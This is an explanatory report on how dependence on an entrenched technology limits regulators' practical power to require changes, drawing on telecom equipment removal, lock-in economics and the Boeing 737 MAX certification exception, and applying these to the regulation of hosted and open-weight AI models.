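# How dependence on a deployed technology limits regulators' power to require changes, and what this means for AI

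## Legal power and practical power over technology in use

Governments sometimes order changes to technologies that people already use, such as aircraft in service, telephone networks, bank computers and, more recently, AI models, but the legal power to order a change does not guarantee that it happens. The U.S. Congress' *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019* (2020) offered smaller telephone and internet carriers money to remove equipment that the United States considered a security risk, especially equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, then made removal compulsory for carriers that take this money or certain federal subsidies. By June 2026, carriers had certified the work complete in 53 of 126 funded projects, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks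 Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026).

Legal power is what the law entitles a regulator to order, as in the FCC's removal rule. Practical power is the ability to get a lawful order carried out at a cost and on a schedule that the government will accept. A regulator can have legal power without practical power even before anyone has missed a deadline. The FCC could write its rule, but under *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2021), the duty to remove equipment depended on Congress first providing funds. Some commenters had objected that removal without reimbursement would be an unfunded mandate.

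The definition depends heavily on the words "that the government will bear". A government that accepted any amount of disruption could force almost any change, for instance by shutting down a rural network on the day the order took effect, but few governments would do so. Practical power is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on politics as well as engineering.

Entrenchment occurs when people have built other systems, skills and contracts around a technology, so that changing it is expensive or disruptive. A hospital entrenches a records program by training its staff on it and connecting its laboratory and pharmacy to it. The hospital's switching cost is what it would have to spend or give up to move to a changed or different product, including retraining, new connections and weeks of slower work. The installed base is all the units or copies of a technology in use, such as every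 aircraft of one type in service.

Rule-makers have several ways of dealing with an installed base. Grandfathering lets existing products, or new versions of them, follow older rules. An old house, for example, may keep a staircase that a new building code would forbid. A waiver releases someone from a rule or deadline. Congress let the FCC give a carrier up to six more months if the delay was not the carrier's fault. Grandfathering and waivers spare the owner some or all of the switching cost. A retrofit, which someone must pay for, is a required change to units already in use, such as a new part that airlines must fit to aircraft they already fly.

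### Four ways an order can fall short

It is easy to call every shortfall a failure of enforcement, but the word covers four different results.

The change may come late, as most of the telecom removals have so far. Those removals sped up as the deadline approached. In December 2025, 13 projects had been finished, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). A late change leaves the public exposed for longer, but it does end the exposure.

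The change may also be weaker than the regulator first sought, covering fewer products or removing less of the hazard, which leaves some of the risk in place permanently. Weakening is hard to detect when it happens before the order is issued. The FCC exempted schools, libraries and rural health care providers from its removal rule, citing the administrative burden, though it also found very little of the suspect equipment there. An agency that expects high costs can ask for less from the start, so full compliance with a modest order is poor evidence that the agency could have enforced a stricter one.

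A waiver is more visible because an official has to grant it, usually with reasons. The official can also attach conditions. When the FCC (2026) extended removal deadlines in May, it required the carriers concerned to give more detail about their progress in every later status update. Waiving a deadline normally delays the change, while waiving the rule itself leaves the technology as it was.

In the fourth result, nobody enforces the order. The rule stays in force, the technology stays the same, and the regulator neither penalises nor formally excuses anyone. This result leaves the least documentation of the four and is the easiest to explain by something other than dependence.

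### Capture and lack of capacity

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, cites the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that highly concentrated industries gain outsized lobbying power and capture their regulators, meaning that the regulators serve the firms they are supposed to regulate. The primer also explains that an enforcing agency needs statutory authority, technical expertise and a budget, and that requirements may go unenforced where it lacks them. Of these, only statutory authority is legal power. A lack of expertise or budget can limit enforcement regardless of how much people depend on a product. For example, an understaffed agency can fail to enforce a rule against a product that few people use.

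Comparing how the same regulator treats new products and products already in use can help separate these causes from entrenchment. An agency without engineers will miss defects in both, while an agency held back by entrenchment should be strict with new products and lenient with those already in use. Capture is harder to isolate because established firms may welcome rules that bind only newcomers, so grandfathering can result from lobbying as easily as from switching costs. The best evidence is then internal cost estimates, testimony and the reasons the agency gave at the time, though these do not always identify the cause.

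The causes also reinforce one another. A widely used product earns its maker money to spend on lobbying, and an agency may come to rely on the maker's engineers to understand it. But Curl and Rozenshtein point out that an industry of a few large firms is also easier to supervise, because the regulator has fewer firms to watch and those firms have more capacity to comply and more reputation to lose.

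### How AI models reach their users

People usually use an AI model as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the model, the trained network that turns an input into an output, from that system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. What a regulator can change, and through whom, depends on how the model reaches the user.

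A hosted model runs on computers its provider controls. Users reach it over a network through a website, an app, or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The provider can change the model or the filters around it, and users receive the change without installing anything.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so that anyone can keep and run a copy. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model responds. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a developer cannot reverse such a release, although it can still open a closed model later. A host can roll out a fix to everyone, they write, while a fix to an open-weight model works only if the people running copies choose to adopt it. The developer also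 can't see what those people do with the model. Some will fine-tune it, that is, train it further on their own data, which can weaken its safeguards even when nobody intends it. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models and so has little reason to exaggerate their drawbacks.

Many people use AI models through products made by firms other than the model's developer. A shop's customer service chatbot, for example, may run on another company's model, which the shop either reaches through an API or runs itself as an open-weight copy. Curl and Rozenshtein note that products can inherit a security flaw from the underlying model, so one repair to the model may protect many products. The same repair may also disrupt products designed around the model's old behaviour.

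### Four orders a regulator could give

In technical terms, the mildest order is to change the model's behaviour while leaving it in service. The provider can add a filter that blocks certain inputs or outputs, or train the model further. An alignment requirement is a legal duty that an AI model's behaviour meet a stated standard, such as not deceiving its users or overseers, and it would most naturally lead to this kind of order.

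A regulator might instead order the provider to replace the model. The provider can switch to an acceptable substitute if one exists. Otherwise, somebody has to train one, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

An order to restrict uses leaves the model unchanged but forbids some of what people do with it. Massachusetts, for instance, limits how its police may use facial recognition. An order to withdraw a model makes it entirely unavailable.

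European law already covers much of this range. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). The article does not mention replacement, though a provider might replace a model to comply. The table shows who would have to act under each order.

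| Order | Hosted model | Open-weight model already downloaded | Another firm's product built on a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter behaviour | Provider changes the model or its filters for all users | Developer publishes a new version; each holder decides whether to install it | Product's maker checks that the product still works |
| Replace the model | Provider sends users' requests to a different model | Each holder installs a different model | Product's maker adapts and retests, or changes supplier |
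| Restrict uses | Provider blocks requests or closes accounts, where it can recognise the use | Regulator has to reach the users themselves | Product's maker drops features or turns customers away |
| Withdraw | Provider shuts off access | Developer takes down the download; existing copies still run | Product loses the functions that need the model until its maker finds a substitute |

With a hosted model, the provider often has to do little to carry out a regulator's order, and much of the burden falls on customers who have built on the model. Any entrenchment would appear among those customers. With an open-weight model, an order can fail even if nobody depends on the model, because no one can reach the copies. That failure comes from a lack of control, so it should not count as evidence that dependence weakens regulators.

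### The claim and what would count against it

The claim here is that as a technology becomes more entrenched, a regulator's practical power to require changes shrinks, even while its legal power stays the same. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2017) describes a related political strategy, in which companies try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators can respond and then mobilise their users for support. In that account, the obstacle is loyal customers, but entrenchment can obstruct an order without any campaign if a hospital or a bank cannot do its work during the change.

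Some recent work applies the idea to AI. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) lists infrastructure lock-in among the factors that can make a course of development difficult or impossible to reverse, and concludes that the timing of regulation matters as much as its content. *Expert Assessment* (2025) describes how past decisions can make later choices harder, and says this risk grows as AI becomes more embedded in infrastructure. The concern resembles the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to change before its problems are known.

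However, finding that a change is difficult is very different from finding that it is impossible. The modest reading of the claim is that entrenchment makes a change harder and slower, while the strong reading is that it prevents the change or removes most of its substance. A mandate that took ten years instead of two but achieved all its aims would support the modest reading and count against the strong one.

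The clearest evidence against the claim that dependence limits regulators' power would be regulators regularly obtaining major changes to heavily used technologies, on time and in full. The claim would also be weaker if orders fell short just as often for products on which little depended, or if industry influence over regulators and understaffing explained the shortfalls. Dependence might even give regulators more power, since a fault in something everyone uses can alarm the public enough to make a government accept expense and disruption it would otherwise refuse.

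Researchers can use theory to identify how dependence might weaken enforcement and under what conditions, but not how often it does. Case histories can trace those steps in the decisions of actual agencies, but the sample is skewed because people tend to write at length about the episodes that went badly. Comparison with successful mandates partly corrects for this. If regulators also changed technologies that were just as entrenched, something other than entrenchment must explain the difference. Such comparisons involve only a few, dissimilar cases, so it is easier to use them to discredit a sweeping claim than to establish a precise one.

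Orders against AI already in use are the most relevant cases, but how informative each one is depends on how much people had built on the system. Curl and Rozenshtein record that the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models over misused data. Deleting a model that few customers would miss proves that the legal power exists, but doesn't show what would happen if thousands of businesses depended on the model.

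## Theories of why dependence weakens enforcement

### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known theory of why technologies become harder to control comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about the harms and are able to change the technology. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) restates the problem as a choice between two bad options. A government can act early, when change is easy but nobody knows enough about the effects to say what should change, or it can wait until the harms are clear, by which time, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

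Collingridge illustrated this with the car. In 1908, a government could have changed the design and use of cars quite easily, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later, the harms were easy to see, but cars were very hard to change. Collingridge attributed this difficulty to interdependence. Other technologies develop around the first one, so changing it means changing them too. A new fuel, for example, needs new engines, refineries and filling stations.

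Collingridge called the control of technology difficult and "not rarely impossible", which is close to the strong claim that entrenchment can leave regulators unable to require changes. But he also wrote that control becomes "costly and slow", which fits the more modest claim that entrenchment delays changes and makes them harder to require, but does not prevent them.

Collingridge also proposed remedies, but people who cite the dilemma tend to neglect them, according to *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). His main advice was to make decisions that are easy to correct, a quality he called corrigibility. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage and costs little to undo. He therefore preferred systems of many small units to those of a few very large ones. Large units can be cheaper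 to run, but they take a long time to build, tie up a lot of capital and need specialised infrastructure. Collingridge studied these traits in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He also recommended keeping several technical options available and choosing options with low fixed costs when the cost of correction is unknown.

Collingridge accepted that flexibility is expensive, and Croy's main objection starts from there. A developer has to decide how much to spend on flexibility, which requires some idea of how likely mistakes are and how much they would cost. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy concludes that Collingridge can't both rule out prediction and recommend paying for flexibility. Croy more modestly proposes that when people know little about a technology, at least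 some of the alternatives under development should be easy to correct.

This objection weakens the remedy more than the dilemma, but Croy also questions how little people know about a technology's effects at the start. The effects of electric cars were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of petrol cars had been in 1908. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, makes a similar point about physical hazards. A new machine that burns fuel produces familiar pollutants, so regulators can anticipate much of the harm and may be able to act before many people depend on the machine.

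### Increasing returns and path dependence

Economists have explained how a technology can become entrenched even if every buyer makes a sensible choice. Their explanation relies on increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. Early events, some of them accidental, therefore influence which technology people use long afterwards, an effect called path dependence.

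The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. According to David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its type bars from jamming, and Remington completed the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and competitors were introducing designs that avoided the jamming problem. Late in that decade, people began to learn touch typing on QWERTY keyboards. By the mid-1890s, the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

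David identifies three causes of QWERTY's persistence. First, typists' skills had to match their machines. Second, each additional QWERTY machine made QWERTY training more useful, and each additional trained typist made the machines more useful. Third, typists could not easily relearn, while manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Nearly all of the switching cost was in people's training, so an engineer who looked only at the typewriter would have wrongly concluded that the layout was easy to change. A regulator can make the same mistake by asking a provider what a change would cost and leaving out the cost to customers. David cautions, however, that one story cannot show how much of the economy works this way.

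*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) turned the idea into a mathematical model. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose A or B and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Buyers also benefit from earlier purchases of the technology they choose, for instance because experience with it has led to improvements. The table uses invented numbers to show what each choice is worth.

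| Buyer | Value of choosing A | Value of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally prefers A | 10 + 0.4 × (number already using A) | 5 + 0.4 × (number already using B) |
| Naturally prefers B | 5 + 0.4 × (number already using A) | 10 + 0.4 × (number already using B) |

At first, all buyers choose the technology they naturally prefer. Because they arrive in random order, A's lead over B rises and falls like a running count of heads minus tails. Eventually one technology gets far enough ahead to attract buyers who naturally prefer the other. If A leads by 13 users, its popularity is worth an extra 13 × 0.4 = 5.2, which is more than the 5 that a buyer who prefers B gives up by choosing A. Everyone then chooses A. With these numbers, the market locks in after 169 buyers on average, and the two technologies are equally likely to win.

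In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, A locks in once its lead exceeds the natural preference for B divided by the value that each user adds. Here that threshold is 5 ÷ 0.4, or 12.5. Lock-in depends on increasing returns. If popularity made no difference, or made a technology less attractive, the two would end up with equal shares. Arthur adds that both technologies can survive if the benefits of popularity level off before one has pulled far ahead.

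Timing also matters for policy because, in the model, the subsidy needed to shift buyers to B grows with A's lead. When A leads by 13, a subsidy of just over 0.2 per purchase of B would win back the buyers who naturally prefer B. When A leads by 100, those buyers would need more than 35, and buyers who prefer A would need more than 45. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), concludes that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily change a locked-in path.

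A regulator's order is more powerful than a small subsidy in one respect, because it can coordinate a change that users would never make separately. Arthur's 1983 paper describes an island where drivers have all come to use the same side of the road. Paying individual drivers to change sides would be useless, since no one wants to change alone. A law that moved everyone on the same morning would remove that problem, although someone would still have to alter the signs and junctions. Buyers in Arthur's model also keep whatever they bought, so the model explains why newcomers go on choosing the leading technology. It does not include the cost to existing users of replacing that technology, which a retrofit or withdrawal would impose.

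The economists Stephen Margolis and Stan Liebowitz dispute how often harmful lock-in occurs. In a 1998 reference article on path dependence, they concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior products had no empirical support in private markets and depended on narrow theoretical assumptions. They added that less is known about lock-in outside markets. They had earlier challenged the evidence that the rival Dvorak keyboard was much faster than QWERTY.

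Much of Liebowitz and Margolis's argument depends on what "inferior" means. Suppose a factory buys a machine and later learns that another would have been better. If switching would cost more than the factory would gain, it may regret its purchase, but keeping the machine is still the right decision. Liebowitz and Margolis call an outcome inefficient only if people could feasibly have reached a better one and failed to. They argue that such cases should be uncommon because somebody can usually profit from arranging the improvement, for example by paying the first customers to switch.

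This objection is a strong reply to the claim that markets often choose badly, but a regulator can face high switching costs even if the market chose well. The factory with the second-best machine would resist an order to replace it whether or not anyone had made an error. The objection still matters for judging regulators, because leaving a technology alone is a reasonable choice if changing it would cost more than the harm prevented. Showing that dependence has defeated a worthwhile rule therefore requires comparing the cost of the change with its benefit.

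### When an order is worth enforcing

Suppose a regulator orders a change to a product and the provider refuses. The government will force the change through only if the harm avoided outweighs the downsides, including disruption to users. The provider can make the same calculation, and if it expects the government to back down, it has little reason to comply. An order is therefore credible only if the government would still want to enforce it after a refusal.

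Suppose that changing a product with *n* users avoids harm of 0.4*n*. If users are independent of one another, the cost of the change might be 0.2*n*. Enforcement then produces a net benefit of 0.2*n*, which grows with the number of users, so a product with a million users is a better target than one with a hundred.

Now suppose that users depend on one another, as banks do when they exchange payments. A bank that changes its system may have to rebuild and retest its connection to every other bank. There are roughly *n*²/2 pairs among *n* users, so the total cost could grow with the square of *n*. Suppose this cost is 0.001*n*².

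| Users | Harm avoided | Cost if users are independent | Cost if users depend on one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 200 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 400 | 160 | 80 | 160 |
| 800 | 320 | 160 | 640 |

With interdependent users, the order is worth enforcing up to 400 users, where the harm it would prevent (0.4*n*) equals the damage enforcement would cause (0.001*n*²). Beyond that point, enforcement would do more damage than the harm itself, so at 800 users the regulator has the same legal power as at 100 but no practical power to enforce the order.

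A larger network makes enforcement less worthwhile only if the cost grows faster than the harm. Squared growth is an extreme assumption because most users deal with only a few others. If every bank were connected to 20 others, regardless of the total number of banks, the cost would again rise in proportion to *n*. Damage from a flaw that spreads from one user's system to the next might also grow with *n*², in which case a larger network would not make enforcement less worthwhile.

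A government may also back down from an order because the cost is more visible than the harm the order would prevent. A hospital that loses its records system for a week can tell a minister what the order did to it, whereas people who escape a harm rarely know that they have. Suppose the government gives each unit of cost three times as much weight as a unit of harm. Even with independent users, a cost of 0.2*n* then counts as 0.6*n* and outweighs a harm of 0.4*n*, so the government backs down although the benefits are twice the costs. Because this happens at every scale, it helps explain why growing dependence weakens enforcement only if the extra weight increases as the product spreads. After a disaster, the government may instead give more weight to harm than to cost.

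The government can sometimes restore credibility by changing the order. If a longer schedule lets users make the change during planned upgrades and so halves the cost to 0.0005*n*², the limit rises from 400 users to 800. The longer schedule also prolongs exposure to the harm, which the simple calculation leaves out. Waivers and partial exemptions can work similarly by removing the most expensive parts of a change. A deadline extension may therefore be a sign that the regulator is preserving its practical power rather than a sign that it has lost it.

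A government may also have reason to enforce an order that is not worthwhile on its own, because if it backs down once, other firms may expect it to do so again. Suppose avoiding this loss of reputation is worth 50. Enforcement is then worthwhile up to 500 users, where the harm avoided (200) plus the reputational benefit (50) equals the cost (250). This benefit could be large for a regulator that deals with the same industry year after year.

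### Growing too big to ban

In the example with interdependent users, a provider that has 300 customers and expects an order has a reason to reach 500 before the regulator acts. Barry and Pollman describe firms that pursue growth partly for this reason. They define regulatory entrepreneurship as a line of business in which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan, and their examples include Uber and Airbnb. Such a firm may start in a legal grey area and count on its users to defend it.

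Barry and Pollman argue that the strategy favours well-funded startups that have mass appeal, can expand rapidly and are well connected to their users, especially if they are challenging state or local laws. Passengers and drivers will object immediately if a city council tries to restrict a popular taxi app, but few people would campaign for the software a bank uses to calculate its risks.

Users may defend even a service they could replace in an afternoon, which makes a ban politically difficult. Officials may still be able to require changes that leave the service running, because users object mainly to losing it. Popularity doesn't guarantee protection, since Congress legislated against TikTok in 2024 despite its huge American audience.

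Showing that a firm deliberately grew too big to ban would require evidence of intent, such as plans, lobbying records or messages to users. Rapid growth is not enough, since almost every startup wants to grow quickly.

### How lock-in can reduce monitoring

Dependence can also weaken enforcement at an earlier stage, by leaving the regulator without evidence. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, study this possibility in a formal model of an AI provider and a business customer. The regulator is present through fixed rules. These set the scale of penalties, the strength of independent audits and a minimum level of openness that the provider must meet before the customer will buy. The switching cost is fixed as well. The events then occur in this order:

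1. The provider chooses how open its system will be to inspection and how much effort to put into reducing harm, which Burnat and Davidson call mitigation.
2. The customer sees both choices and decides whether to adopt the system. If it does, it builds the system into its work and chooses how closely to monitor it.
3. Harm either occurs or does not. Usable evidence is more likely if the system is open and the customer monitors it closely, and the regulator penalises the provider when such evidence exists.

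Monitoring costs money, and it helps the customer only if evidence of harm brings a benefit such as compensation or better terms. A customer that could credibly threaten to leave would get more than one that couldn't. In the model, the share of the loss that a customer can recover with evidence is divided by 1 + *s*, where *s* is the switching cost. A customer that would recover everything when *s* is 0 recovers half when *s* is 1 and a tenth when *s* is 9. It therefore monitors less as its switching cost rises.

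The provider anticipates this. More openness than the minimum would cost money and also help the regulator to build a case, so the provider stops at the minimum. It then chooses its mitigation according to this rule:

mitigation = (scale of penalties ÷ cost of mitigation) × (exposure from ordinary evidence + exposure from independent audits)

When the customer monitors less, the provider faces less exposure from ordinary evidence and makes less effort to prevent harm. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance, meaning that the provider meets the visible requirement but does less to reduce harm than would be best for society. An inspector who checked only the paperwork could not tell whether the customer was able to leave.

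In the paper's worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the provider does nothing, and reducing it to zero is best for society. With a switching cost of 9 and no independent audits, the probability is 0.37. Reducing the switching cost to 1 lowers it to 0.27, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real companies.

Burnat and Davidson treat lock-in as amplifying the problem but not necessary for it. Their equations give a probability of harm of about 0.21 when the switching cost is zero, there are no independent audits, and everything else is unchanged. The customer is free to leave, but monitoring remains costly and the provider still limits what outsiders can see. Lock-in raises the probability to 0.37, so more than half of the risk would remain without it. Sufficiently strong independent audits eliminate the harm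 at any switching cost. Burnat and Davidson identify other remedies that do not depend on the customer's monitoring, including liability for harmful outcomes and incident reporting, which the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems.

The result about audits assumes that the regulator always penalises the provider when it has the evidence, regardless of how enforcement would affect users. A government that already knew about a defect, but could not accept the disruption of repairing it, would gain little from another audit. It would need a less disruptive repair or a substitute. One can tell whether a real agency lacked evidence or could not accept the disruption by looking at what it knew when it failed to act.

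The model also cannot show what happens as a provider grows, because it contains only one provider, one customer and a single round of decisions, with an assumed switching cost. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that scale is only part of the background. They also make predictions that researchers could test, for example, that customers who have integrated a system more deeply will monitor it less. But simply comparing customers by depth of integration might mislead, because firms that integrate AI deeply may differ from others in their risks and their ability to manage them.

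### Why a large provider may be easier to regulate

Size can also work in a regulator's favour. A large provider has a known address, a legal department and profits to pay a fine with. If it runs a hosted model, the regulator can change the service for every customer with one instruction. If those customers were spread across a thousand small providers, the regulator would have to investigate each one, and some might disappear before it found them. This extends Curl and Rozenshtein's point that a few large firms are easier to supervise.

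Fines are especially useful when a government could not tolerate a shutdown. A provider may not believe a threat to close a service that hospitals need, but a fine takes money from the provider and leaves the service running. The regulator can repeat the fine until refusing costs the provider more than complying. Fines work well when the provider resists because it doesn't want to spend money. They work less well when the change itself would disrupt customers, because any method of enforcing the change would lead to the same disruption.

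Concentration may also make switching harder. If one firm supplies most of a market, its customers have few alternatives, and competitors may not have the capacity to take them all at once. A provider's dominance could therefore make it very difficult for a regulator to have a product withdrawn, even though it would make it easier to have the product altered.

A technology's growth can also strengthen the political case for regulating it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a common pattern in pollution control: advocates fail in their first one or two attempts, but as the number of cars or factories rises, it becomes easier to show that the harm justifies action. Meanwhile, engineers develop better and cheaper controls. Coal-fired power was deeply entrenched, yet the article cites estimates that tighter controls reduced annual US deaths from its pollution from 23,600 in 2004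 to 13,200 in 2010. Regulators achieved this without closing the industry, which counts against the strong claim that dependence prevents them from requiring changes. The remaining deaths, and the decades of pollution before the controls, are consistent with the more modest claim that dependence delays and limits those changes.

The public may also respond to dependence by demanding more control over the technology. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that recent scenarios in which humanity gradually loses power to AI include only the feedback that makes the loss worse. Organised opposition and political conflict could slow or reverse it. The same criticism applies to any theory in which users of an entrenched technology only defend it, since the people who rely most on a product also have the most to lose from its defects. Jedlička's argument is theoretical and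 does not show how often opposition succeeds.

According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, regulation has been slower and more contentious when scientists discovered a new way in which an established product caused harm, as with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Control is also difficult when the danger depends on how people use a general-purpose technology, because regulators have to follow many separate uses. The article includes AI among the technologies too varied and loosely defined for a single set of controls to fit well.

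The article's main examples of strict control over large, complicated systems are nuclear power and civil aviation. There are few nuclear plants, aircraft designs are highly standardised, and technically competent organisations operate both. Inspectors can therefore monitor them closely, and lessons from one failure spread quickly to other operators. Almost everyone agrees that a reactor accident or a plane crash is unacceptable, so there is little opposition to strict safety rules in general. These examples suggest that regulators can keep control of technologies that millions of people depend on. But the article appeared before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, and a good overall safety record does not show whether an aviation regulator can require a costly change to a design that airlines already rely on.

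## How the Boeing 737 MAX kept older certification rules

Airlines have flown the Boeing 737 since the 1960s, and Boeing has repeatedly updated the design instead of replacing it. The latest generation, the 737 MAX, entered service in 2017 with cockpit alerts that fell short of the standard for a newly designed airliner. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, could have required the MAX to meet that standard but granted an exception. After two MAX aircraft crashed, Congress set a deadline for meeting the standard, then lifted the deadline for the two versions of the MAX that were about to miss it.

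### Type certificates and the Changed Product Rule

An airliner's design needs a type certificate, and each aircraft built to that design needs an airworthiness certificate. A manufacturer that changes an approved design normally applies for an amended type certificate. It needs a new one only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine substantially the whole design.

When manufacturers amended an old certificate to cover a new version of an aircraft, they could once keep largely to the rules in the original certificate. The FAA tightened the requirements in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and making more changes to old ones.

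Under the resulting Changed Product Rule, a change and every area it affects must meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies. The current text, in eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, allows the manufacturer to use an earlier version of a standard in four situations:

- The FAA finds that the change is not significant. A change is always significant if it abandons the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original approval.
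- The change does not affect the part of the aircraft concerned.
- Meeting the current standard would not contribute materially to safety.
- Meeting the current standard would be impractical.

Compliance can count as "impractical" even when it is technically possible. According to The Seattle Times' *Boeing pushed FAA to relax 737 MAX certification requirements for crew alerts*, FAA guidance allows an exception when full compliance would cost substantially more but improve safety very little. Switching costs are therefore part of the legal test. A manufacturer whose customers would have to retrain thousands of pilots has a better case for an exception than one with no customers yet.

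### The crew-alerting exception

Crew alerts are the lights, sounds, vibrations and messages that warn pilots of a problem. The modern standard requires a hierarchy of alerts, according to AviationPros' *Boeing May Ask Congress To Extend MAX 10 Exemption from Safety Rule*. The most urgent alerts must reach pilots through two senses, such as hearing and touch, and pilots must be able to suppress false alerts.

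Boeing has had a more advanced crew-alerting system since the early 1980s, which displays written messages and recommends what to do. The company has installed it on every later jet except the 737. Boeing considered it for the MAX, but the Boeing engineer Curtis Ewbank wrote in an ethics complaint reviewed by The Seattle Times that the company identified the necessary changes and then abandoned the plan because of the overall cost. Mike Carriker, Boeing's chief pilot for product development, told the newspaper that the 737 did not have enough sensors.

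Boeing instead asked the FAA for an exception, arguing that compliance would be impractical. The exception procedure was private, but if Boeing had requested an exemption, which is a separate procedure, the FAA would have had to publish the request and invite comments. In April 2014 the FAA accepted Boeing's argument and struck out four clauses that would apply to any new jet.

Boeing estimated in its submission that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion in 2013 dollars, including redesign, documentation and training. The change would have affected 75,000 pilots and many mechanics and engineers. The total combines Boeing's expenses with those of its customers, so it does not show how much of the cost was for engineering.

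Boeing set this cost against what it considered a small safety benefit. By 2011, 737s had flown 321 million hours. Boeing identified three fatal accidents between 2002 and 2011 in which poor alerting had played a part. They killed 218 people. In one of them, a Helios Airways flight in 2005, the crew mistook a cabin pressure warning for another that used the same horn. Boeing had since added a light to distinguish the two, and had also made changes in response to the other accidents. It concluded that the MAX's accident rate would not differ significantly from that of the previous generation.

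But each of these changes addressed a kind of confusion that had already killed people, whereas a general standard is meant to prevent kinds that nobody has yet encountered. The FAA never required airlines to make two of the three changes on older aircraft. A Boeing engineer complained anonymously to The Seattle Times that the company had acted only after fatal accidents. An FAA safety engineer, also anonymous, was more sympathetic to Boeing and questioned forcing a change that would have a huge effect on the industry without a big increase in safety.

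### Why pilot training favoured the old design

Boeing's case relied heavily on commonality, which means that different versions of an aircraft share cockpits and procedures so that pilots can move easily between them. About 6,400 737s were flying at the time, and Boeing did not expect the MAX to make up most of the world's 737 fleet until around 2030. Until then, many pilots would fly both generations. Much of the difficulty of switching came from what pilots had already learned, as it did for typists with the QWERTY keyboard.

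The House Transportation Committee's investigation of the MAX found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous generation. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more aircraft, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and almost $400 million. In 2015, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 warned that some customers lacked the simulators. In August 2016, the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training, which it estimated would take about two hours.

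The committee concluded that the goal of avoiding simulator training had hampered safety features and encouraged managers to play down risks. One such risk came from the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new software that compensated for how the MAX's larger engines affected its stability. Boeing recognised early that adding MCAS might lead the FAA to require simulator training.

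Some of this pressure came from Boeing's own choices rather than from the installed base. Retraining pilots would have been expensive under any contract, but Boeing chose to promise the discount, which gave it another reason to resist the regulator. Congress later changed *Title 49* of the U.S. Code to bar manufacturers from offering buyers financial incentives related to pilot training before the FAA has decided what training a new airliner requires.

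Deference to Boeing may also have played a part. HeraldNet's *New safety issues raised on Boeing 737 Max and 787 Dreamliner* describes a series of old 737 features that FAA safety engineers wanted Boeing to fix before certification. FAA managers let them through after managers on Boeing's side insisted they were not problems. But deference alone does not explain why the FAA would apply the four alerting clauses to a new Boeing jet but not to the MAX, whereas entrenchment does. Entrenchment also tends to reinforce itself, because each exception enlarges the installed base of aircraft and pilots that can justify the next one.

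### The 2020 deadline and the 2022 waiver

One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor misreported the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS, which relied on that sensor alone, responded by pushing the nose down. The false reading also kept the stick-shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, going throughout both flights. The alerting standard requires a way to suppress such false alerts, but the FAA had excused the MAX from that requirement.

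Flaws in the design and certification of MCAS played the largest role in the accidents, according to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*. But a 2022 report to the FAA, quoted in AviationPros' *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10, Report to FAA Critiques*, called the alerting exception "a critical link" in the events that led to them. Poor alerting probably contributed to the crashes, but it is much less certain that modern alerts would have prevented either one.

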